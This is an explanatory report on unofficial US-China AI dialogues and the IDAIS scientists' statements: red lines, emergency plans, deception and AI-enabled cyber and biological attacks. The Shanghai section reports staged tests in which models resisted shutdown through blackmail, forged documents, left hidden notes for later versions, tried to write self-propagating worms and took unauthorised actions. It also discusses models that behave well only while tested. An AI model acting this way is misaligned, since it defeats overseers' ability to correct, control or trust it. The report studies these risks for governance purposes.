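# Unofficial AI dialogues between China and other countries: what they have agreed and what it changed

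## Unofficial AI dialogues with China: what they are and how they work

Unofficial AI dialogues with China are private meetings in which scientists, former officials and policy scholars from China and other countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Think tanks, universities and small non-profit groups organise them. One of the oldest, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in October 2019. A series for senior scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), followed in 2023. Some dialogues publish joint texts, but these do not bind any state.

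Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes one example, the US-China AI dialogue that the White House announced in September 2026. In Track 1.5, officials join private experts but attend in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 includes only private experts. They may have close contacts in government, and many once held office, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. The term comes from efforts to settle conflicts between groups, and *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) notes that handbooks for practitioners are still mostly written with violent conflict in mind.

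### The risks on the agenda

Much of the discussion concerns frontier risk, the danger of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. The harm can come from misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from a system's own behaviour. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, defined the category in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) to cover highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as bioengineering. The definition excludes autonomous weapons, although military AI is the main subject of some dialogues.

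Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a program that keeps copying itself to new computers after its operators order it to stop.

Threat modelling means setting out who or what could cause a harm, the capability and steps involved, the target, and what could stop it. Someone modelling an attack on a water utility might start with a non-state actor (a person or group acting without a government's authority), such as a criminal gang. They would then specify an AI system good at finding software flaws, trace the steps from a flaw to the pumps, and mark the points where the AI developer or the utility could stop the attack. People who disagree about how likely the attack is can then find the step they disagree about.

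Ambiguous terms complicate these dialogues. The usual Chinese phrase for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also covers AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack and theft. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, notes a similar ambiguity in President Xi Jinping's call for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. The two sides also differ in their priorities. American officials tend to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, and Chinese officials about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

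### Why governments put up with unofficial talks

Official channels between Washington and Beijing are easily disrupted. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues and climate talks. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two countries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

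Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council after the military talks stopped. She told NPR that her side "floated some ideas" in Track 2 meetings about how the talks could resume, at what level officers should meet and on what topics. Officials then took the results back to formal channels for negotiation. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue at their summit in Woodside, California, in 2023.

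Beran is a sympathetic source, since she is about to lead the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group that runs several Track 2 dialogues. She also says the ideas started with officials who already wanted the channel back, and that the experts' meetings gave them an easy way to see how the other side would react. Her account is good evidence that a government can use Track 2, but much weaker evidence that experts can change what a government wants.

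Deniability lets governments test ideas in these dialogues at little risk. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore ideas, not policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Governments can adopt part of it or walk away. Edelman added that serving officials also rely on outsiders because they have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies.

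Participants value the candour of these talks. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR that people discuss sensitive matters more openly when they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the talks produce a kind of road map of each side's views and likely reactions. He said Track 2 talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but they need some government support on both sides to work and do not make up for a lack of leadership.

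Governments also see a risk in unofficial dialogues, as officials may see a private meeting as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. President Johnson's administration kept its distance from the conferences because it feared being attacked for dealing with "communist stooges".

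### From invitation to briefing

In October 2023, when few AI dialogues existed, Guest and colleagues wrote what is still the fullest guide to running one. They drew on Pugwash, handbooks of Track 2 diplomacy and their own knowledge of AI governance, but said they had limited experience of safety dialogues. Actual dialogues depart from their advice in several ways.

On the American side, the convener of a dialogue is often a think tank. For example, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convenes Track 2 dialogues between US and Chinese AI experts, according to his author's note in Singer and Munga (2026). On the Chinese side, the convener is usually a university centre, such as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), or an independent group, such as Concordia AI.

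The convener needs funding that neither side will distrust. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend foundations with no party affiliation or known position on China. Private philanthropy pays for much of the field. Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Li argues that this money explains why AI dialogues outlasted the freeze in relations while climate cooperation, which depended on sponsorship by national leaders, shrank. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because foundations can pay for flights and hotels but cannot provide the support Kennedy had in mind,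 such as issuing visas or making an official listen.

The guide favours delegates who are well connected to the institutions the dialogue hopes to influence, willing to look beyond official positions, and mostly trained in AI. It also suggests inviting people from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers, though most countries strong in AI are US allies. In practice, technical experts were scarce for some time. Concordia AI found in 2024 that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Chinese participants include people from both universities and industry. The guests on CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), who had long Track 2 experience, came from Tongji University, Fudan University and the research institute of the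 technology company Alibaba.

Organisers set non-attribution rules before a dialogue begins. They usually choose the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some organisers also withhold all or part of the participant list. This secrecy protects delegates from the public and the press, but Guest and colleagues thought it neither possible nor desirable to hide the names from governments.

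The guide recommends discussing technical questions, which have clearer right answers than political ones. It advises against dwelling on military uses, because discussing national security encourages each side to think about winning. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks, by contrast, made national security their subject. A facilitator keeps the discussion moving and points out when people are talking past each other. One practitioner cited in the guide broke a deadlock by observing that each group was waiting for the other to move first, because each thought its own politics messy and the other's orderly. If the full meeting gets stuck on a question, a smaller working group can discuss it separately. Progress tends to be uneven. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks for seven years, described meetings that seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden gains.

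If the participants want a public text, they have to draft it, which creates a conflict between candour and publicity. A text attracts more notice when well-known people sign it, but the people with the most to lose may prefer not to. Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from what participants tell their own institutions in private.

The last step, the briefing, is the least visible, and it can reach companies as well as ministries. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff and others at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. The audience in Washington is harder to reach. Li observes that the Americans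 who attend Track 2 meetings and those who brief congressional committees on AI mostly work in separate professional circles.

A small poll by Kimmel points to the same gap. He asked seven former US officials who had experience negotiating with China, and six people active in Track 2 or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll proves little, because Kimmel found only thirteen people, through his own contacts and referrals, but it is a reason not to assume that governments share the optimism of people in the dialogues.

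### How unofficial the Chinese side is

Chinese delegates usually have closer ties to the state than their foreign counterparts. Guest and colleagues expected this in 2023 because the Chinese government probably has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does. As an example, they said the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI model developer funded by the central and city governments, arguably had no American equivalent.

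Individual careers show the same closeness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three of the leading figures in CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that acts as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, one of the conveners of IDAIS, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

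Concordia AI is a partial exception. In its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, it describes itself as independent and neither affiliated with nor funded by any government. It still works within the Chinese system, and in 2025 it was the official AI governance adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi attended the following year.

"Unofficial" therefore describes the capacity in which a person speaks, and an unofficial delegate may still be close to power. American delegations also include many former officials, but these may have no contact with the current administration. Chinese delegates' closeness to their government may limit what they can say, and it leaves foreign colleagues wondering, as Li puts it, whether they are hearing independent analysis or a message from the state. It also gives the delegates a better chance of passing on what was said. Soviet scientists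 at Pugwash were likewise closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. A Chinese signature on a joint text is thus a fair sign that the authorities could accept the wording, but not that they have adopted it.

### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI's report of May 2024 counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. It counted each series of meetings once, so IDAIS, which had met twice by then, was one of the eight. Only two of the eight focused on frontier risk. The United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues across all subjects.

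The field has grown since. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) noted an increase in Track 2 dialogues after 2023. In July 2026, Concordia AI announced a 2026 edition of its report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and in September Kimmel put the organisation's count at 12. He did not say what period the count covers or how many of the dialogues deal with frontier risk, and he called them all "Track IIs", whereas the earlier eight included Track 1.5. The rise from 8 to 12 is therefore only a rough measure of growth, and it does not show how much of that growth was in dialogues on frontier risk.

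### What outsiders get to see

The most prominent product of these dialogues is the consensus statement, a public text that participants sign as individuals. Other dialogues produce a glossary of terms in both languages, or paired essays in which an author from each side answers the same question. Many release a short summary of outcomes or publish nothing.

| Output | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
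|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | Who will stand behind one wording, and the least that all of them accept | Objections, deleted passages, and the views of governments |
| Glossary | Where one term means different things to each side | Whether officials on either side use the definitions |
| Paired essays | Each side's own argument, with the disagreements left in | How the authors answered each other in the room |
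| Summary of outcomes | The topics, and the points the organisers chose to report | Who said what, and how many agreed |
| Nothing public | At most, from a participant's remarks, that a meeting took place | Whether anyone agreed on anything |

Signed texts often carry a disclaimer. In *Singapore Consensus 2026*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) state that contributors speak "in their individual capacities", which applies to Xue, Yao and the other Chinese members of the steering committee as well as the Western members. Even so, a public text can reassure each side in a way that a private briefing cannot. Guest and colleagues argue that when experts from both countries state their concern publicly, each side has less reason to assume that the other will not reciprocate its precautions.

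Meetings that publish nothing are harder to assess. Sacks attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and called them "very substantive", but outsiders cannot check that judgement. She says the lack of a public text helps people speak freely, so a meeting that published nothing may have failed or may have been very useful. The public record also overrepresents agreement, because groups that fall out usually have nothing to sign.

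## The scientists' statements of 2023 to 2025: red lines, emergency plans and deceptive AI

IDAIS began in October 2023, when four senior computer scientists invited colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The four were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Russell's research centre, the safety non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation were partners in the meeting.

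The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. Heide also co-wrote the 2023 guide to safety dialogues. The organisers state in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Each of the first four meetings ended with a consensus statement, and a fifth followed in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

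### Ditchley, October 2023: registration and shutdown

The scientists met from 18 to 20 October, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They released their statement on 31 October, the day before governments opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text and the names of its 19 signatories.

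The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They thought the most capable models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and they saw a serious risk that later systems would escape human control. They wrote that even AI that did what its designers wanted could destabilise institutions.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger. It uses *jiang*, which usually means "will", where the English has "may". It also calls for developers to obtain the regulator's approval, while the English calls for them to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". The demands are otherwise much the same.

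The scientists wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

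The Ditchley statement was the first in the series to propose red lines, but it listed none and left governments to define them. Crossing one would mean immediately shutting down the system and all its copies. A developer could shut down a model that runs only in its own data centres. Shutting down an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, would be far harder because anyone may have a copy that cannot be recalled. The signatories did not explain how governments would find and stop such copies.

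### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and about two dozen people signed its statement. New signatories included Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a Turing Award winner who received a Nobel Prize later that year. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, also signed, but nobody from a leading Western AI company did.

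In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories set out five red lines and described the list as incomplete.

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | What an evaluator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes building new systems of similar or greater ability | How much human involvement is enough |
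| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Which gains in influence are undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Make people "substantially" better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons | How much the same people could do without the system |
| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious, and how little human help makes an attack autonomous |
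| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | How to detect a deception that succeeds |

The red line on deception protects the tests for the other four. For example, a model that hid its hacking skill during an evaluation would pass the cyberattack test, making the result worthless.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what an AI system is able to do, while the line on power-seeking concerns what it does. Abilities are more useful to test, because evaluators can look for them before a model's release. They are also harder to ban, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps defenders find and repair the weakness.

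To enforce the red lines, the scientists proposed that each country register models and training runs above set thresholds and adopt requirements aligned with a global standard. International auditors would check each country's rules against the standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Washington and Beijing would both have to let outsiders judge their domestic rules, which is a lot to ask of either. Developers would carry the burden of proof and could meet it with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists repeated the demand for a third of research spending but left out the automatic shutdown proposed at Ditchley.

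The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says that on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. It says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. Reported enthusiasm from unnamed officials is weak evidence that anyone in government adopted the list.

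### Venice, September 2024: plans for an emergency

The Berggruen Institute hosted the third meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the institute's magazine Noema, called the result the group's most substantive consensus so far. The institute had an interest in saying so, but the Venice text does go further than the Beijing list in explaining how a government might use a red line. Its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic also signed, the first employee of a leading Western AI company to do so.

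IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from the wider contest over AI, and made three proposals.

To prepare for emergencies, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure of information about models, incident reporting, contingency plans, and tripwires, which are warning signs chosen in advance to trigger a response. If a model escaped from a company's servers, for example, the national authority could identify it from the register, alert its counterparts abroad and follow a plan that all of them already had. The statement does not specify who could declare an emergency or whether other states would have to act on the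 declaration.

Under the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and a state could require outside experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued. After release, automated checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

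This procedure is workable, but it requires a high-confidence safety case, which a developer could hardly produce. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist, and that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. If taken literally, the framework would therefore stop work on the most capable models until that science was developed. Some of the scientists would accept that. Russell had said at Ditchley that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

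The third proposal was for research on verification, meaning methods that could check a safety claim without exposing secrets. A government that restrains its own companies wants to know that its rival is doing the same, but neither will open its laboratories to the other. The methods would first be used domestically, for example to confirm a developer's test results. Later, states might use independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips to check each other's declarations of large training runs. New global funds would pay for the work and grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, a looser target than the one-third share in the earlier statements.

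### Shanghai, July 2025: deception

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the World AI Conference there. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre.

The scientists focused on deception because they thought the evidence had changed. They wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to work against their creators' attempts to keep them safe and under control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this claim as the main departure from the previous statements, which had described the risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

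Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that when its newest model was told during a safety test that it would be shut down, it tried to blackmail its creator by threatening to reveal an affair. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found the model attempting to forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes both cases. Staged tests like these can show that a model will sometimes behave this way, but they give little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

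Deception could also defeat the early-warning thresholds and safety cases proposed at Venice. Both rely on test results, and a model could detect a test and behave well only until it ends.

The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after release. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. They called for globally verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Most of the red lines agreed in Beijing had concerned abilities instead of actions. It may be easier to agree that a model must never deceive its operators than that it must never be able to, but inspectors who wait for a model to deceive someone may act too late.

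Bengio, Yao and Hinton signed, as did Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. IDAIS's published list also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps write standards. Their signatures gave the series a closer link to the people who draft rules for Chinese companies.

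### What would count as crossing the replication line

The red line on autonomous replication or improvement covers two abilities, of which replication is easier to define. To copy itself, a model would have to obtain its own parameters, find a computer able to run them, start up there and keep running. An evaluator can test each step separately. But two equally skilled models could fall on different sides of the line because of how their developers distribute them. Obtaining an open-weight model's parameters means downloading a public file, while obtaining a closed model's means stealing them from a guarded server.

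Improvement has no such end point, and the condition about human approval and assistance is ambiguous. If an engineer tells an AI agent to train a better version of itself and then leaves it to work alone, a human has approved the work but not assisted with it. If the red line requires both, the agent has crossed it. If approval is enough, the red line forbids only unauthorised self-improvement, and a company could automate its entire research programme as long as someone approved it.

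In March 2024 this was mostly a drafting problem. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so the two readings now lead to different conclusions. On the strict reading, the laboratories are deliberately approaching the red line, and some of their routine work may already cross it. On the permissive reading, they could continue as long as a person authorised each project, however little that person understood it.

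TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote in September 2026 that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" of autonomous learning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The passage appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by MIRI, an American research group that has long warned about loss of control. The committee was describing, as a present development, something close to what the Beijing signatories had wanted to rule out, although a trend across the field, in which people still make many of the decisions, is different from one system improving itself alone.

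The Beijing text makes developers responsible for the measuring, and the Venice text adds auditors and national authorities. A few laboratories and state institutes have begun the work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with separate red lines for self-replication and for "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", each with an earlier warning level. A companion report tested 18 leading models against these levels. The word "uncontrolled" favours the permissive reading, since it leaves room for AI research that people supervise.

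Other evaluations bear less directly on the red line on replication. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts the episode, which caused no known harm. An unauthorised action can be far less serious than replication, so the number of actions does not show whether the models crossed the line. Apollo's 2025 tests came closer, because the model tried to write self-propagating worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, although such worms do not copy the model itself.

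The evidence therefore shows that models have attempted some of the steps towards replication in tests. A yes-or-no line on self-improvement has become hard to use. A more practical rule might limit how many research decisions a system may make without human review, but none of the four statements sets such a limit. Measurement also needs more research, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment among the priorities.

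*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a narrower alternative in which companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours, including any unauthorised transfer of a model's parameters out of the developer's hands. An investigator could establish whether and when such a transfer happened, but the report would come only after the model had left the developer's control.

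### Were the signatories chosen to agree?

Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines. A sceptic could object that the organisers had invited people who were already worried, and the signatures give this some support. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements, and Hinton, Fu and Xue signed three. Four of the Safe AI Forum's own staff signed in Venice. No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

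The Chinese participants also belong to a particular circle within China. Yao, Fu and Xue help to lead CnAISDA, a network that faces "substantial domestic challenges", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

The statements are therefore poor evidence of what AI scientists in general believe, and four such statements are much weaker evidence than four independent findings of agreement. They do show that eminent people from both countries, including executives of Chinese AI companies, were willing to sign the same specific warnings. That was not obvious before October 2023, and selection does not account for it, since a person who privately worries about AI may still refuse to sign.

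The second objection is that nobody could enforce the lines as written. Words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" leave the hard decisions to someone else. The lines are also worded as rules for AI systems, but a regulator can fine or prosecute only people and companies. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three statements. In a paper on red lines against existential risk, he, Guan and other colleagues address this problem by arguing for constraints on the actors behind advanced AI as well as on the AI itself.

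Defenders of the Beijing list can answer that people need to agree on what to measure before they can set a threshold. The text supports this answer, since its signatories promised to build on the list at later meetings and called for methods to make the lines operational before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. In Venice they again said that they needed more scientific consensus, and they suggested the early-warning thresholds.

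That answer was good in 2024 but is weaker now. In 2025, more than a year after signing the list, Zhang Ya-Qin was still calling for investment in research to define red lines, and Tse proposed an international effort for the same purpose, according to ITU. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is the clearest attempt to define them, but it came from one institution, without the agreement of other developers. Historical precedent also only partly supports starting with a broad list. The Geneva essay argues that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology and usually start with small, practical instruments.

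### Where the red lines reappeared

The five Beijing red lines are the one recorded case of a direct route from a private meeting to an intergovernmental summit, which took about two months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Concordia AI cited the red lines, naming deception and autonomous replication as examples, and proposed an international testing network to warn when any system approached them. However, Concordia AI comes from the same small field as the dialogue's participants, and citing a proposal at a summit does not mean that governments accepted it.

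Among technical documents, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework offers the strongest evidence of the statements' influence. Its red lines cover replication, autonomous research, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and strategic deception, which match most of the Beijing list. It adds persuasion and collusion between AI systems but has no separate line for power seeking. Researchers from the laboratory signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting in the month it released the framework. Influence is likely, but its source is hard to isolate. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting but two months before the scientists in Venice recommended early-warning thresholds. Concordia AI notes that the framework resembles those of developers in other countries.

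The Seoul summit explains Chinese companies' safety promises better than IDAIS does. Seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their language strongly resembled that of the commitments AI developers had made at Seoul, such as red-teaming to find severe threats. An update in July 2025 added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but didn't specify the risks, so it includes none of the five red lines. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

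Chinese standards documents cover several of the same risks as the scientists' statements, but the record does not show that the statements influenced them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, published in September 2024, mentions the possibility that future AI will replicate itself and seek power, behaviours similar to those in two of the Beijing red lines. It treats them as risks to watch but does not ban them. TC260 presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government policy of 2023. In September 2025 the committee issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. These resemble Venice's emergency plans in outline, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that they do not explicitly cover frontier risks.

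The phrase "red lines" reached its widest audience through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 ahead of the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The wording is close to that of the Shanghai statement two months earlier, but this does not prove that one borrowed from the other. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a follow-up report by The Future Society, one of the campaign's organisers, covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as the Beijing scientists did, and adds human rights, lethal autonomous weapons and AI control of critical infrastructure.

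## The 2026 London statement on AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks

The IDAIS scientists held their fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and concentrated on the harm that people could do with AI. The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Tsinghua University reported that Heide had led a delegation to its College of AI a month before the meeting to discuss safety with Yao and other researchers. The university's Chinese news page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement in both languages.

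Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* describes the decision. The London statement's signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, but they did not name any model.

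### Why rival governments might share a threat

The signatories argued that AI lowers the skill malicious people need to cause harm and raises the amount of harm they can cause. Some frontier systems can now carry out, for anyone with access, offensive work that used to take specialists weeks. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also let one attacker go after many targets at once.

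As a result, abilities that only states had or could afford are becoming available to terrorist groups, criminals and lone individuals. The statement's examples are cyberattacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control.

The signatories expected cyberattacks to come first and biological attacks to follow more slowly. They did not explain why, but one likely reason is that an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, while someone making a pathogen still has to grow and handle it in a laboratory.

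The London statement concludes that states face a common threat and should commit to preventing it, with a particular responsibility on the United States and China. This conclusion depends on limiting the subject to non-state actors, as the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's paired essays also did. Washington and Beijing accuse each other of hacking, and neither would welcome a text about its own operations, but both have reason to worry about a gang that could black out one of their cities.

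The English and Chinese versions of the statement define non-state actors differently. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation, whatever their motive. A private company that hacks under a government contract could therefore fall within the English definition but not the Chinese one.

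The statement closes with an appeal to governments that want AI to succeed. It compares a serious AI-enabled catastrophe to the Chernobyl disaster, which damaged civilian nuclear power for decades even though later reactors were much safer. A more obvious translation problem here is that the English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese puts hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version explains where its figures come from, so they are best read as rhetoric.

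### Testing, access controls and a legal compact

The most demanding proposal on cyberattacks would require testing before release for any model that reached a set threshold of hacking ability. Governments and developers would set these thresholds jointly. If the test results warranted it, the developer would have to delay wider release to give software makers time to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

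The signatories wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They had reason to distrust promises, because Chinese companies had done little to fulfil their Seoul commitments. However, the statement does not specify whether the compact would be a treaty, a set of national laws or contracts between each government and its developers. It also sets no penalty for a company that releases a model early.

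In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted international auditors to check each country's rules. Their London proposal for evaluation is more modest, asking leading AI jurisdictions to develop "domestic capacity" to test models for hacking ability. The Chinese version uses *zizhu*, a word that suggests self-reliance as well as independence. Both governments could accept this more easily than foreign inspection, but it gives each little reason to trust the other's results.

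Under other measures, developers would give a powerful model first to trusted defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software, then check the identity of other users and monitor them for misuse. Governments would share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders and strengthen critical infrastructure. Over the longer term, governments would pay to replace old systems and to translate code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

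For biology, the scientists recommended tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the organisms it handles. Authorities would get early access to models that might give substantial help with biological weapons, so that developers would not decide alone what to do with them. Until broader defences matured, only vetted researchers would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets.

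The statement also calls for mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders. Companies that make genetic material to order for laboratories can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. Someone with an AI-generated design for a virus would still need the physical material, so screening can stop an attack even if every safeguard on the AI model has failed. The signatories wanted countries to coordinate because a buyer refused in one country could otherwise order from another.

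### Why the passages on open-weight models matter

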